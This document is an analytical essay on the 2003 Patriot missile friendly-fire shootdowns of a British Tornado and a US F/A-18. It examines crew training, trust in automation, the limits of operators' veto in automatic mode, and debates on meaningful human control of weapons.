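The phrase "trusting the system without question" is central to the argument, but its origin is unclear. Hawley notes that several terms he quotes without a citation come from the boards' classified reports, so this phrase, which also has no citation, may come from one of those reports. A board could have copied it from a training document, heard it from soldiers, or coined it as a criticism. It would show what the Army taught if it came from a training document, but only what the investigators concluded if it was their criticism. In 2017 Hawley described trusting the system without question as the Army's "stance" before the war, which makes it sound like official policy, but he cites no document for it.

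The Defense Science Board also found that crews had learned to trust the software. This gives some independent support and makes a norm of trust quite likely, but some of what happened in 2003 suggests that the trust was not unconditional. According to Hawley, after the Tornado was shot down, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby, apparently because they wanted a second look before the system fired. Someone in the chain of command was therefore questioning the system, though the soldiers at the consoles may not have been. The F/A-18 was shot down while this arrangement was in place.

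The Tornado engagement can also be read as self-defence rather than blind faith. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which promotes missile defence, describes it this way, saying the crew expected to be hit within seconds.

How much the crew's trust in the system mattered depends partly on how long they had to act. Hawley wrote in 2007 that they had less than ten seconds, while the British account gives about a minute. In ten seconds, even a sceptical crew could have done little to check the label. With a minute, they might have asked another unit, although poor communications would have made that difficult. If Hawley's figure is correct, excessive trust is a weaker explanation of what the crew did.

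In 2006, Hawley and colleagues defined "positive human control" as firing decisions based on conscious problem solving rather than uncritical acceptance of the system's recommendation. An officer who weighs the evidence and agrees with the computer gives the same order as one who simply goes along with it, so no one can tell from the shot alone whether the crew thought about it. An investigator would need the soldiers' own accounts of what they considered, or a record of how often they had rejected the computer's labels before, and Hawley provides neither.

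### Why the analysts put little blame on the crews

The team was careful not to blame the operators too much. It traced their shortcomings to decisions made years earlier by the people who developed the concept, wrote the software and procedures, trained the crews and commanded the units. Hawley argues that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and what Patriot's culture rewarded. He wrote in 2011 that finding "no surprises" was the most surprising thing about the assessment.

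The Army's board of inquiry recommended a general officer reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown, because he had not terminated the engagement after the missile was launched. The board thought he had enough evidence at the time to do so. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and the reasoning "an obvious example of hindsight bias". He doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18, since they had fired at a target the system identified as a ballistic missile.

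That reply does not fully answer the board's point. The director needed only enough reason to doubt that the target was a ballistic missile, and time to act on that doubt, even if he did not know it was an F/A-18. Hawley does not describe the evidence the board had in mind, so the public cannot judge whether it was available in those seconds or only looked clear afterwards.

Following training is a good excuse for a mistake that the training made likely if the soldier saw nothing to contradict it, but a weaker one if the soldier ignored contrary evidence. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had hardly any such evidence, so the analysts' defence applies well to them. If the board was right about the F/A-18, the defence applies less fully to the tactical director in that shootdown, though he too had been told to trust the system.

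Looking beyond the individuals also had a practical purpose. Vane wanted to prevent another incident, and a reprimand would do little if the next officer had the same training and software. But spreading responsibility over 25 years of decisions leaves nobody in particular answerable for them. Hawley names groups, such as developers and trainers, but no individuals.

Patriot only partly fits the view of some later writers that responsibility lies almost entirely with design. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation that lists Patriot among its examples, describes the risks of brittle and opaque weapons as "upstream design problems, not operator problems" and argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in the field. But the Army's original guidance was to leave Patriot's automatic mode off, and commanders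 and crews began using it in 1991. The people who controlled several of the causes in Hawley's model, including training and the choice of crews, could have changed them without redesigning anything.

### Two failures and no comparison

The team studied these two engagements because they had gone wrong, and it had no comparison group. The American batteries deployed for the war, up to 40 according to the Defense Science Board, all had the same branch culture and broadly the same training, but most shot down no friendly aircraft. The culture therefore cannot explain why particular batteries fired and others did not. The missing communications equipment and the position of the aircraft are more likely explanations.

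Vane had asked about the branch rather than individual batteries, but answering his question also requires comparisons. To show that the culture made fratricide more likely, one would want to study crews trained to doubt the system, or crews who saw a false missile and held their fire. There was at least one near miss to study. When Kadish testified, he was asked about the two allied jets that were lost and another that was nearly fired on. Hawley's accounts of the project leave that incident out. If that crew had the same training and the same faith in the system, it would be worth knowing what prevented the shot.

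Data on more incidents would help. Gadsden and Outteridge looked at what countries could gain by sharing their fratricide data and what stood in the way. But Patriot has shot down so few friendly aircraft that even a complete international record would give an analyst only a handful of cases.

Hawley answers that the model explains events in a "broad, conceptual manner" and was never meant as a step-by-step reconstruction. That fairly describes what Vane requested. It makes the model harder to test, but it can still be tested. Pre-war training material that warned crews about misclassified tracks would count against it, as would testimony that a crew had doubted the label and fired for some other reason. If either exists, it is most likely in the boards' files.

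Two shootdowns are not enough evidence to support the claim that the incidents were "almost inevitable." If λ is the expected number of friendly aircraft shot down in a war of that size, and the shootdowns are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ). Two losses are compatible, at the 95% level, with a λ from about 0.24 to 7.2, so the chance of at least one shootdown was between about one in five and near certainty. These numbers alone can't distinguish a problem that had been building for years from bad luck.

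Hindsight makes the first possibility look more obvious than it was, because earlier decisions look like steps towards an outcome that is now known. But much of what the model describes was already true in years when Patriot shot down nobody. Hawley objects to hindsight in the board's treatment of the tactical director, and the same objection applies to his own phrase about incidents waiting to happen. He wrote in 2007 that the project staff had tried to avoid hindsight bias, but he was referring to their review of the Army's older human-factors assessments, not to the model of the shootdowns.

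Hawley's main defence is that he warned developers in 1992, though he had little evidence about excessive trust then. Others also reached part of the diagnosis before his team did. An air defence information paper dated 19 September 2003 listed training and interoperability problems as possible contributors to the friendly-fire incidents. It was also written after the shootdowns, but it shows that Hawley was not alone in his concern about training.

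Events after October 2004 provide a better test of the model. If its account of the causes was right, crews who still trained in the old way should have kept making the same kinds of mistake. Hawley reports that they did so in a 2006 field test of new Patriot software, where simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent". Hindsight about 2003 cannot explain that result, although Hawley's team also evaluated the soldiers' performance in the test.

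## Inexperienced crews and training that rarely showed a false target

A US Army officer could qualify as a tactical control officer, the person who approves a Patriot battery's targets, after roughly four months in a Patriot course for new officers and as little as four months of on-the-job training in a unit. The enlisted soldier at the next console, the tactical control assistant, could qualify after a 19-week course and as little as four months in a unit. More than half of that course dealt with maintaining the equipment rather than fighting with it.

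Hawley and colleagues gave these figures in their 2006 training report after talking to people who knew the courses, and warned that estimates varied. The figures date from after the war, but the crews of 2003 probably had about as much training, since Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had still not lengthened it substantially.

### Who held the key posts

The branch tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in both the battery's shelter and the battalion's, according to Hawley's 2007 review. He names the posts but gives no ranks or months of service. The Ministry of Defence describes the crew that shot down the Tornado as "fully trained". That presumably means they had completed the required training, but the public cannot tell how long they had been doing the job.

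Hawley also claims that the Army reduced its crews' experience and training after the 1991 Gulf War. He gives no figures and cites no document, so the size of the reductions is unknown.

Soldiers also changed jobs often. Hawley wrote in Armed Forces Journal that Patriot units were "very turbulent places personnelwise". He attributed some of the turnover to the two wars under way at the time and some to routine moves, but "a considerable amount" to the normal workings of the Army's personnel system, which made it hard to keep anyone in one job long enough to become competent. His team made these observations in 2004 and later, after the Iraq war had begun, so turnover may have been lower when the crews of 2003 were training.

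Turnover can greatly reduce the time a crew has experts at the console. Suppose, for illustration, that a soldier reaches the console nine months after starting training, becomes an expert at 24 months, and leaves for another job at 33 months. He spends 24 months at the console, but only nine of them, or 38%, as an expert. If the Army kept him there for 48 months instead, without changing the training course, the share would rise to 69%. For a crew with two such soldiers, posted independently, the chance that both are experts on a given day would rise from about 14% to 47%.

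Turnover also breaks up crews who have learned to work together, though this may be easier to fix. Hawley and Mares cite research on Army aircrews, published in 1995, in which training in crew coordination worked as well as keeping the same people together. They suggest that Patriot units could do something similar, provided each soldier is already good at his own job.

### How long the job takes to learn

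The 2006 report describes expertise in three stages, taken from the psychologist Donald Norman. A learner first accumulates facts, then turns them into skill through long practice with a coach, and finally reorganises that knowledge into a better understanding of how the whole system works. People who reach the third stage can predict what the system will do, while those who haven't can follow instructions when everything works but are often lost when something unexpected happens.

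Norman put the minimum for an entry-level expert at 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time effort. Anders Ericsson and Neil Charness put the transition from novice to expert at 10,000 hours. At Norman's pace, a new Patriot officer's eight months come to about 1,700 hours, a third of his minimum. But Norman meant his figure to apply to any complex activity, and Hawley and colleagues had no measurements showing that a Patriot officer with 5,000 hours catches more false targets than one with 1,700. Their case that eight months was too short is reasonable, but it does not establish 5,000 hours as a threshold.

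Hours on an automated system may also teach a crew less. The psychologist Gary Klein argued in 2003 that when a computer filters information, newcomers never see the raw cues from which they would learn to recognise a situation. A soldier who has only seen labelled tracks has had little practice in working out what an unlabelled one might be. The 2006 report raises but does not answer the question of whether operators should learn on less automated equipment first.

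For comparison, the report describes two other organisations. Federal Aviation Administration controllers who guide aircraft between airports needed 28 to 40 months to qualify. They spent four months at an academy, with about two instructors per student, and then two to three years as apprentices. An Israeli tactical control officer needed at least 31 months, including time served in a unit. Each Israeli crew had three officers, all first lieutenants or captains. Anyone who failed a periodic examination came off alert duty automatically.

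The stages listed in the report add up to ten months for an Israeli soldier to become a senior tactical control assistant, only one more than the American minimum. The officers differed much more, because Israel chose them from its best sergeants, who had already worked at the assistant's console. Israeli training was also entirely about fighting the air battle, while the American assistant spent much of his course on maintenance.

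Hawley and colleagues do not claim that either organisation has found the right length of training, and they do not compare error rates. The controllers also have an advantage no Patriot unit can copy, because they handle real traffic every day and soon find out whether a decision was good. Patriot crews hardly ever fire, so nearly all their practice at engagements must come from simulation. This makes the content of the simulated battles at least as important as the number of months.

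### The faults in the training

The 2006 report lists eight faults, which it calls "Training Demons" and says the team observed routinely in air defence and Army training:

1. Trainers do not work out what the job now requires. The Army had designed Patriot to fight aircraft but was using it against ballistic missiles, and the report warns against merely updating an old task list in such a case.
2. Planners put their faith in simulators and games before deciding what people need to practise.
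3. Courses last a fixed time, and everyone finishes together whether or not they have learned the job. The 19-week enlisted course looks like an example. An Israeli trainee stayed a junior assistant for anything from four months to a year, depending on his progress.
4. Classes teach people about the job instead of how to do it.
5. Crews play through a scenario with no expert watching and correcting them. The team saw a lot of air defence training of this kind in units.
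6. Standards cover single tasks and not the whole job. A trainee could pass every task in turn and still be "clueless" about fighting the air battle.
7. Instructors do not explain why a decision was good or bad.
8. People rely on folk wisdom, such as the belief that whatever worked for them will work for the next soldier.

The report includes no specific Patriot example of the faith in simulators, the classroom teaching, the lack of explanation or the folk wisdom, and no figures for how often the team saw any of the faults. Many Army courses probably have several of these faults without anyone shooting down a friendly aircraft, so the list is more useful as advice to trainers than as an explanation of the 2003 shootdowns.

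The complaint about standards is the one most closely connected to the shootdowns, because the Army's board of inquiry also wrote that Patriot was "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Units certify their crews in numbered steps called tables, and Hawley and Mares identify the limited standard as Table VIII, the entry level for a Patriot crew. The team's interviewees often said that a Table VIII certificate amounted to a "learners permit". A crew at this level could handle a battle in which things were what they appeared to be, but might struggle with an ambiguous one.

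The 5th Battalion of the 7th Air Defense Artillery Regiment, for example, gave soldiers 90 days after arrival to pass Table IV, which covers individual skills, 180 days to reach Table VIII as part of a crew, and 270 days to reach Table XII. The simulated battles became more intense at each stage, but not necessarily more ambiguous. A crew could learn to deal with many real missiles at once without ever having to judge whether a target was real.

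Soldiers may have started at a lower level than their certificates implied. They were supposed to reach Table IV in their initial course, but unit trainers generally told the team that new soldiers had not, and said the same of new officers. Hawley and Mares take no position on this, and schools and units in any army may well blame each other for poor soldiers.

Hawley says that pre-war training focused too much on certifying crews for the unit's roster and too little on developing their skill. Commanders had a practical reason for this, because units report their status partly by how many certified crews they have, and a crew counts whether or not it could spot a mislabelled aircraft. Hawley and Mares accept that units may need to certify crews at 180 or 270 days for these reports, but warn commanders not to assume that a certified crew is qualified.

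### Drills and false alarms

The Army's board criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over the "exercise of high-level judgment". Drills suit tasks such as packing up a battery and setting it up again, where the steps come in a fixed order and an examiner can check each one. In an air battle, the right next step depends on what the crew sees, and there may be several acceptable ways to reach the same result. Hawley and colleagues thought the branch was teaching both kinds of work in much the same way.

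The RAF board criticised the training of the battery that shot down the Tornado for a different reason. According to the Ministry of Defence, the training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than on identifying false alarms or threats specific to Iraq. The board counted training and firing doctrine together as one of eight contributory factors.

The British board criticised the content of the crews' training, and the American board criticised the method. Adding a few false alarms to the existing drills could have answered the British criticism, but it would not have satisfied the American board, because crews soon learn to expect a false alarm that always looks the same. Jens Rasmussen, who studied how people run complex industrial systems, wrote in 1986 that trainees come to treat an abnormal event as routine when it is repeated. They may then recognise the faults they have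 practised but fail to suspect a new one.

According to the British summary, crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Hawley later described Patriot's culture in almost the same words, but his version ends with "without question". The British text supports the view that the crews' trust came at least partly from Army teaching, not only from attitudes that grew up in the units. It does not support the stronger claim that crews learned never to question the system. It is also not fully independent of the American investigation, since the two inquiries ran in parallel and shared information, and either could have taken the wording from the other.

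The claim that threats in training were almost always real is a fairly safe inference, though no published source counts the false targets in pre-war scenarios. The RAF board found that training had not focused on false alarms. Hawley reports that operational tests had turned up misclassified tracks, but that this information never reached operator training. The Defense Science Board recommended that crews train on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises", which suggests that they had not been doing so. Hawley also says the Army changed its training after the war to include incidents like those of 2003.

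In his research on experts, Klein found that when time is short, experienced people recognise the situation as one they have seen before, recall what they did then, and quickly imagine whether it would work again, rather than listing and comparing their options. This is fast, and usually reliable if their experience matches the situation they face. His findings suggest that a crew that had seen hundreds of missile symbols in training, all of them real missiles, would have learned only that pattern and would recognise a mislabelled Tornado as a missile just as quickly.

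This kind of training also cannot distinguish a good crew from one that simply agrees with the computer. Suppose crews practise on 200 tracks that the computer has correctly labelled as missiles. A crew that accepts every label scores 100%, while a more careful crew that checks each one but wrongly rejects two scores 99%.

Now suppose that the same two crews are tested with ten false labels among the 200. The crew that always accepts the label scores 95% and has ten errors to review with its instructor. If the careful crew catches seven of the ten false tracks and again rejects two real missiles, it makes five errors and scores 97.5%, which now puts it ahead.

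A crew that scored 95% overall might still pass despite getting all ten false tracks wrong, so trainers would have to report its result on those tracks separately. They would also have to decide how much worse it is to ignore a real missile than to shoot at a friendly aircraft. According to Hawley and Mares, a scenario loses its training value after about three uses with the same people, who recognise it and begin to game it. By the fourth run, a crew may know which ten tracks are false without being any better at spotting new ones.

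Training can also include too many false targets. If half the missile symbols in practice were false, crews might learn to hesitate over real missiles. Trainers can reasonably show more false targets than crews would see in a war, since crews need enough examples to learn from, but they should tell crews about the difference.

### How far better training could have helped

The RAF board thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. On this view, waiting would probably have been enough even if the crew never worked out what the track was, but their training had taught them to engage early.

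Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, but knowledge of Iraq's weapons might have helped the crew judge how likely that was. The RAF board thought the computer's criteria should have reflected the known Iraqi threat. A crew that knew the same facts would have had some reason to think a real anti-radiation missile less likely than the display suggested. On the rough calculation given earlier, a crew trying to minimise deaths should have fired only if it put the chance of a real missile above 40%. Training on the specific threat could have moved the crew's estimate below 40%, though nobody can say whether it would have.

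The time available limits how much any of this could have helped. If the crew had a minute, as in the British account, they could have spent part of it waiting. In the ten seconds that Hawley gives, they would have had to recognise the situation immediately, and they had seen nothing like it in training.

Longer courses would also have done little to prepare crews for faults that the trainers had never heard of and so couldn't include in scenarios. Christopher Wickens and two colleagues reported in 2005 that people can work with imperfect automation if someone warns them what goes wrong and why. Such a warning costs much less than another year of training. The Army's own tests had shown that Patriot sometimes labelled aircraft as missiles, so the Army could have told crews before the war about the problem and the conditions in which it occurred.

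Without that warning, more of the old training might have made matters worse. Klein and Linda Pierce (2001) described crews who become so good at their routines that they believe they are ready for combat, a condition they called "experiosclerosis". A second year of drills with no false targets could have made Patriot crews faster and more confident in the same mistaken belief.

By 2017 Hawley had less confidence in training. He still thought that expertise was necessary for using Patriot safely, but he was more doubtful that it was sufficient. In 2006 he and his colleagues had wanted crews to learn when to trust the system and when to doubt it, though they wrote that it was "not clear" that even well-prepared operators could make that judgement. In 2017 he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon. He pointed out that simulators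 are least useful for extreme situations, which are when a person has to step in.

The F/A-18 shootdown involved a simpler training problem. According to Hawley, the tactical director did not realise that ordering the launchers to ready would make one of them fire. Commanders had begun keeping launchers on standby only after the loss of the Tornado, so pre-war courses probably did not cover the practice. Learning what the order would do did not require 5,000 hours, and a short drill, repeated until the director remembered it under pressure, might have been enough.

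## The crew's veto in automatic mode

Once Patriot's computer has selected a friendly aircraft to fire on in automatic mode, the crew can save the aircraft only by stopping the engagement. An operator has to notice the track, doubt its label, find evidence that contradicts the label, and enter the command to stop. The operator has to do this before the missile launches, or at the latest while it is in the air.

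The consoles did offer some contrary evidence. *Blue On Blue*, Riggs's 2004 report for a Dallas television station, mentions a display called track amplification data, which an operator could call up by pressing a tab. It showed whether an object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. Riggs had travelled with a Patriot battalion before and during the invasion. According to his unnamed sources, the missiles that hit the F/A-18 were launched before anyone could check this data.

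Hawley says the crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds, while the British inquiry says they had about a minute. In ten seconds an operator might be able to open and read one extra display. If the battery was in semi-automatic mode, as the British account suggests, running out of time would have saved the aircraft, because Patriot would not have fired without approval. The limits of the veto therefore help explain the shootdown only if the battery was in automatic mode.

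### A veto that works one time in ten

The veto works only if the operator completes every step, so its chance of success is lower than that of any single step. As an invented example, suppose an operator has a 0.5 chance of noticing a false target in time, a 0.4 chance of diagnosing it once he has noticed it, and a 0.5 chance of acting in time once he has diagnosed it. Diagnosing it includes both doubting the label and finding the evidence. Multiplying the three chances gives 0.1, so the veto would stop one false engagement in ten. Nobody has published measurements of these chances for real crews.

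| Change (all numbers invented) | Notice | Diagnose | Act | False engagements stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Better noticing | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 14% |
| Better diagnosis | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 15% |
| Faster action | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 14% |
| Perfect diagnosis | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 25% |
| All three improved | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 51% |

Improving diagnosis, the weakest step, helps more than an equal improvement at any other step, but no single improvement helps very much. Even an operator who diagnosed perfectly would still miss half the false targets and act too late on half the rest. To stop nine out of ten false engagements, he would need to succeed about 97% of the time at every step.

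The steps also share the same few seconds, so a slower diagnosis leaves less time to act. Suppose training teaches operators to make more checks. The extra checks double the chance of a correct diagnosis to 0.8, but they take so long that the chance of acting in time falls to 0.25. The crew would still stop only one false engagement in ten. Training in diagnosis helps much more if the checks are quick or the crew has time to spare.

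### Few decision leverage points

Hawley also objected to the design of automatic mode, which would limit even an excellent crew. He called it "mostly an all-or-none operating mode" with few "decision leverage points", meaning places where operators can influence how the computer conducts an ongoing engagement. A better design might let a crew require its approval before the computer fires at anything descending towards a friendly air base, while still letting it fire automatically at other threats.

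Crews apparently had some choice about which targets automatic mode covered, since Hawley describes the batteries in the F/A-18 case as being in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode". But such a setting would not protect an aircraft that the computer mislabeled as a ballistic missile, because the computer would apply the rule for ballistic missiles.

An operator also needs more than a veto. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) argues that control over an autonomous system depends on being able to predict what it will do, including when it will fail, as well as to correct it. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the tactical director failed to predict how the system would respond to his order.

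### From standby to launch

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders put launchers on standby but left the batteries in automatic mode. The computer could still classify a track and select it for engagement, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This gave commanders the chance they wanted to review an engagement before firing, and doing nothing would now prevent a launch rather than allow one.

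The arrangement gave the crew some control over firing, but it had a serious flaw. Bringing a launcher to ready is normally a preparatory step, and an officer might well order it while still deciding whether to fire. In automatic mode, the same order also authorised a launch, because it removed the only thing preventing the computer from firing.

On 2 April, according to Riggs's sources, the display at Echo Battery showed a highly credible ballistic missile. Several batteries were tracking it, and the computer calculated that it had been launched from Iraq and would hit Echo's position. The battalion's coordination centre confirmed the track. Seconds before the predicted impact, an officer at the centre ordered Echo to bring up its launchers. Hawley identifies the officer as the tactical director, quotes the order as "Bring your launchers to ready", and says he only wanted to prepare to engage.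 The system then fired automatically.

Riggs's report, published thirteen years before *Patriot Wars*, also describes the order as setting off an automatic launch, so Hawley is not the only source for that detail. According to Central Command's summary, however, the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary may be describing the order by its effect. But if the director did mean to fire, the main error was the misidentification, and confusion about the mode played little part.

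Riggs's sources agree with Central Command that the track was the F/A-18 itself, mislabelled. Their account is hard to check because Riggs does not name them and had left the battery before the shootdown. He also reports that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working, which made an accurate reconstruction nearly impossible.

Before the invasion, Riggs saw firsthand that the battalion had trouble with false missile tracks. In Kuwait, he watched soldiers follow a missile symbol until an employee of the manufacturer burst in and yelled "Don't shoot!" The soldiers told him that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. This is hard to reconcile, at least for this battalion, with Hawley's claim that users believed the computer would not confuse aircraft with missiles. It also makes the crew's failure to doubt the track on 2 April more puzzling. Riggs's sources say that the symbol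 did not resemble any false track they had seen before, so their experience of false tracks may have made this one more convincing.

About 100 miles to the south, the crew of Alpha Battery saw their display reclassify the other F/A-18 from an unknown target to a ballistic missile. They had orders to launch, according to Riggs's sources, but the officers waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. Alpha was further to the rear and had more time. Hawley's account of the project lacks this kind of comparison, which suggests that a Patriot crew could recognise a false target if it had time to look.

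The Alpha incident is weaker evidence for the veto. In automatic mode with launchers at ready, the computer would not have delayed a launch while the officers studied the data. Alpha must have been in semi-automatic mode, had its launchers on standby, or already stopped the engagement. In either of the first two cases, the officers could prevent a launch by waiting.

### The proposed reprimand

The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the engagement once the missiles were in flight. According to Hawley, the board's reasoning did not include the order that started the launch.

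Riggs's account gives some support to the board's view that the director had enough evidence to abort. The coordination centre's display showed a second target, which the radar had identified as unknown, and a crew that had time to examine flight data held its fire that same night. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial rewrite of an NBC News story, says the military investigation found that soldiers had violated standard procedures for launching the missiles. The rewrite is a weak source and the official summary gave no details, so it is unclear whether the violation involved the director.

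Hawley's charge of hindsight counts against this, as does the little time the director had. According to Riggs, the display showed the target destroyed a few seconds after the launch. If the director had not expected his order to fire anything, he would have had only those few seconds to realise that missiles were on their way, doubt the target, confirm the doubt and order an abort.

Hawley's defence is therefore convincing for the period after the launch, unless the board had evidence it has not made public. The order is easier to criticise, because a tactical director ought to know what his orders will do. But the people who introduced the standby arrangement after the Tornado shootdown were also responsible for making sure he knew.

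Apparently nobody was punished. In a press report reposted by the AI Incident Database, a Central Command spokeswoman said investigators had determined that "no disciplinary action was warranted". Hawley does not say what became of the recommended reprimand. The pilot's father, Dennis White, a former Air Force pilot, had told Riggs he worried that low-ranking soldiers would become scapegoats for technical problems.

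### Positive human control

Hawley writes that systems like Patriot must operate under "positive human control", but that nobody has ever clearly defined this requirement. He cites a law that barred federal agencies from funding certain missile-defence systems if they could open fire without an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Failing to use a veto is hardly an affirmative decision, but the law covered strategic defences against missiles early in their flight, so by its wording it would not apply to Patriot.

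In their 2006 training report, Hawley and colleagues define the term as deciding whether to fire by conscious problem solving. They treat it as one aspect of effective human supervisory control, in which soldiers, not the machine, decide whether to fire. They write that this supervision must be "actual and not theoretical or abstract".

Under this definition, positive human control depends on how the crew decides, not on the mode alone. An officer in automatic mode who weighs the evidence and deliberately lets the launch proceed has it, even if he turns out to be wrong, while an officer in semi-automatic mode who approves every recommendation without thinking does not. According to Hawley, the people responsible for these systems used a much weaker standard, which required little more than "a warm body" at the console.

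Hawley concluded in 2017 that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "is a de facto fully automated system". In Armed Forces Journal in 2011, he had written more cautiously that inadequate training combined with extensive automation "can result in" such a system. In the invented example, a battery whose crew stops one false engagement in ten would still fire at nine of every ten false targets it would have fired at without a crew, which is close to the full automation Hawley describes.

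But the claim puts too much weight on training. An expert with five seconds to act might do no better than a novice, in which case training the crew would not make the system any less automated in practice. Crews and commanders also make decisions before an engagement begins, such as which mode to use and whether to put launchers on standby.

Crews could also refuse to follow the system. The day after the F/A-18 shootdown, according to Riggs's sources, Echo Battery's radar displayed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the coordination centre and had authority to shoot, but its commanders no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. The battery's training could hardly have changed in a day, but the shootdown had given its commanders a strong reason to doubt the system. Hawley's phrase therefore describes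 an automatic engagement with seconds left much better than it describes the crews' conduct as a whole.

A crew with an ineffective veto may also make commanders more willing to use automatic mode. Scharre, quoted by the defence news site Breaking Defense, said that an inattentive person in the loop provides only "the illusion of human judgment". A commander who would never let the system fire with the shelter empty might accept automatic mode because two soldiers are at the consoles. If their veto works one time in ten, the risk is nearly the same as with an empty shelter.

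### The case for automatic mode

Hawley accepts a high level of automation against mass missile attacks, which could overwhelm operators who tried to control each engagement. He also warns that crews can trust automation too little and restrict the system so much that it cannot defend them.

Requiring approval could keep the same invented crew from firing at most real missiles. Suppose that in semi-automatic mode it approves any missile label it doesn't doubt. It would fire at a false target only if it noticed the track, accepted the label and approved in time. The chance of that is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15%, compared with 90% in automatic mode. But it would also have to notice and approve every real missile in time. Even if it never doubted a real one, it would fire at only 25% of them (0.5 × 0.5).

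With nine real missiles and two false targets, as in 2003, automatic mode would on average engage all nine missiles and 1.8 of the false targets. Semi-automatic mode would engage about two missiles and 0.3 false targets. A real crew would probably do much better in semi-automatic mode, since approving a launch takes less time than investigating a track. Still, some delay is inevitable, and in semi-automatic mode it can let missiles through to the people under attack.

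In 2003, crews had to detect and engage Iraq's short-range FROG-7 missiles within roughly 90 seconds, according to the Arms Control Association's summary of a report on the war. If a crew needed 15 seconds to review each track, it could review six in that time, so if ten missiles arrived together, four would go unreviewed. The report recommended that the Army consider putting more senior officers in charge of batteries, which might improve rapid decisions without changing the mode.

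After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire even in self-defence. They now needed specific permission for each engagement. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that to be practical, and he thinks the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came during the war, so nobody found out how much the rule had weakened the defence against them.

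The argument for automatic mode is strongest during a mass attack when few friendly aircraft are flying. Neither condition held in the 2003 war. Commanders could have switched to automatic mode only when they saw signs of a heavy attack, but they would have had to recognise those signs in time, and they feared that even one missile might carry chemicals.

### Patriot in debates about human control of weapons

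Since then, scholars have used the shootdowns as evidence about autonomous weapons. Many of them discuss "meaningful human control", which means human involvement that is more than a formality. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode, 2021) summarises a report on 28 air defence systems by Bode and Tom Watts. They argue that decades of developing, testing and using such systems have gradually reduced meaningful human control over particular uses of force, and that this has set a bad precedent for what counts as control.

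The Army's growing reliance on Patriot's automatic mode up to 2003 fits their argument well, but the trend later reversed. In a 2011 letter in Armed Forces Journal, *Controlling armed robots*, Hawley wrote that the Army was backing away, "albeit slowly", from using Patriot in fully automatic mode. The Army had also added a Weapon Safe control, which requires operators to approve each engagement.

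Bode and Watts also examine other air defence systems, which helps show whether Patriot's problems are unusual. Their companion work, *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021), describes the operator's role in the Crotale, a French short-range missile system, as a "time-restricted veto" and gives the system's response time as six seconds. If an operator had to notice, diagnose and stop a mistaken engagement within that time, the veto would offer very little protection. Watts and Bode acknowledge that public information about such systems is incomplete and sometimes contradictory, and that they are uncertain what rules of engagement crews follow.

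Their report also examines well-known failures. Drone Wars UK (2021), which helped publish it, lists the two Patriot shootdowns and the destruction of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020. Like Hawley's team, the researchers chose cases for their outcomes, so the cases cannot show how often a veto works.

Scharre asks only whether human control is effective in preventing accidents, setting aside law and moral responsibility. He argues that requiring a person to approve each engagement creates a natural fail-safe. Alpha Battery's restraint supports his argument if its launch needed approval. But if the battery that shot down the Tornado was in semi-automatic mode, its crew approved the mistaken engagement, which counts against his argument.

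He also warns that an autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. The fifteen missile symbols on Echo's display show how this might have happened with Patriot. In automatic mode with its launchers at ready, the battery could have fired at one friendly aircraft after another before anyone stopped it.

Scharre and Hawley are not independent sources on what happened in 2003. Scharre thanks Hawley for comments on his own 2016 paper and wrote the preface to Hawley's *Patriot Wars*. The Breaking Defense article relies on both men, and Scharre picked its case studies. The article also states flatly that the Tornado battery was in automatic mode, though the British account suggests otherwise.

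The shootdowns have also come up in newer debates about artificial intelligence, with New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* citing them as precedents after a more recent friendly-fire incident over Kuwait. The comparison is more useful for understanding the operator's task than the software. People had programmed the criteria Patriot used to classify the Tornado, so the RAF board could examine them afterwards and see that they were too broad. Investigators may find it much harder to work out why a system that learned its own criteria made a mistake. But an operator with ten seconds to overrule either kind of system would face much the same difficulty.

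## Old test records, new field tests and interviews with crews

Late in a 2006 field test of new Patriot software, the officer who represented Patriot's users to its developers asked Hawley's team how everyone had missed the problems the team was describing, despite more than 20 years of Army human-factors work on the system. Hawley and his colleagues went back through the old assessments and test reports to find out.

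The old test records date from before the shootdowns. The field test and a later set of interviews show what Patriot crews did and thought afterwards. Evidence from these other years is a useful check on the 2004 investigation.

### What the assessors checked

The Army set up its Manpower and Personnel Integration (MANPRINT) programme in 1985 to make developers take account of people, training and safety. Patriot was already in service by then, so the programme's assessors never had a chance to question the original design. They did assess the upgrades, and were still doing so in the 1990s, after crews had begun to use automatic mode.

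The early assessments dealt mainly with controls, display features and symbols, which the military design standard MIL-STD-1472 covers. Assessors also relied on what Hawley calls user juries, panels of experienced people who answer questionnaires and give interviews. He found that the assessors evaluated later upgrades in much the same way, as though operators still ran the system by hand.

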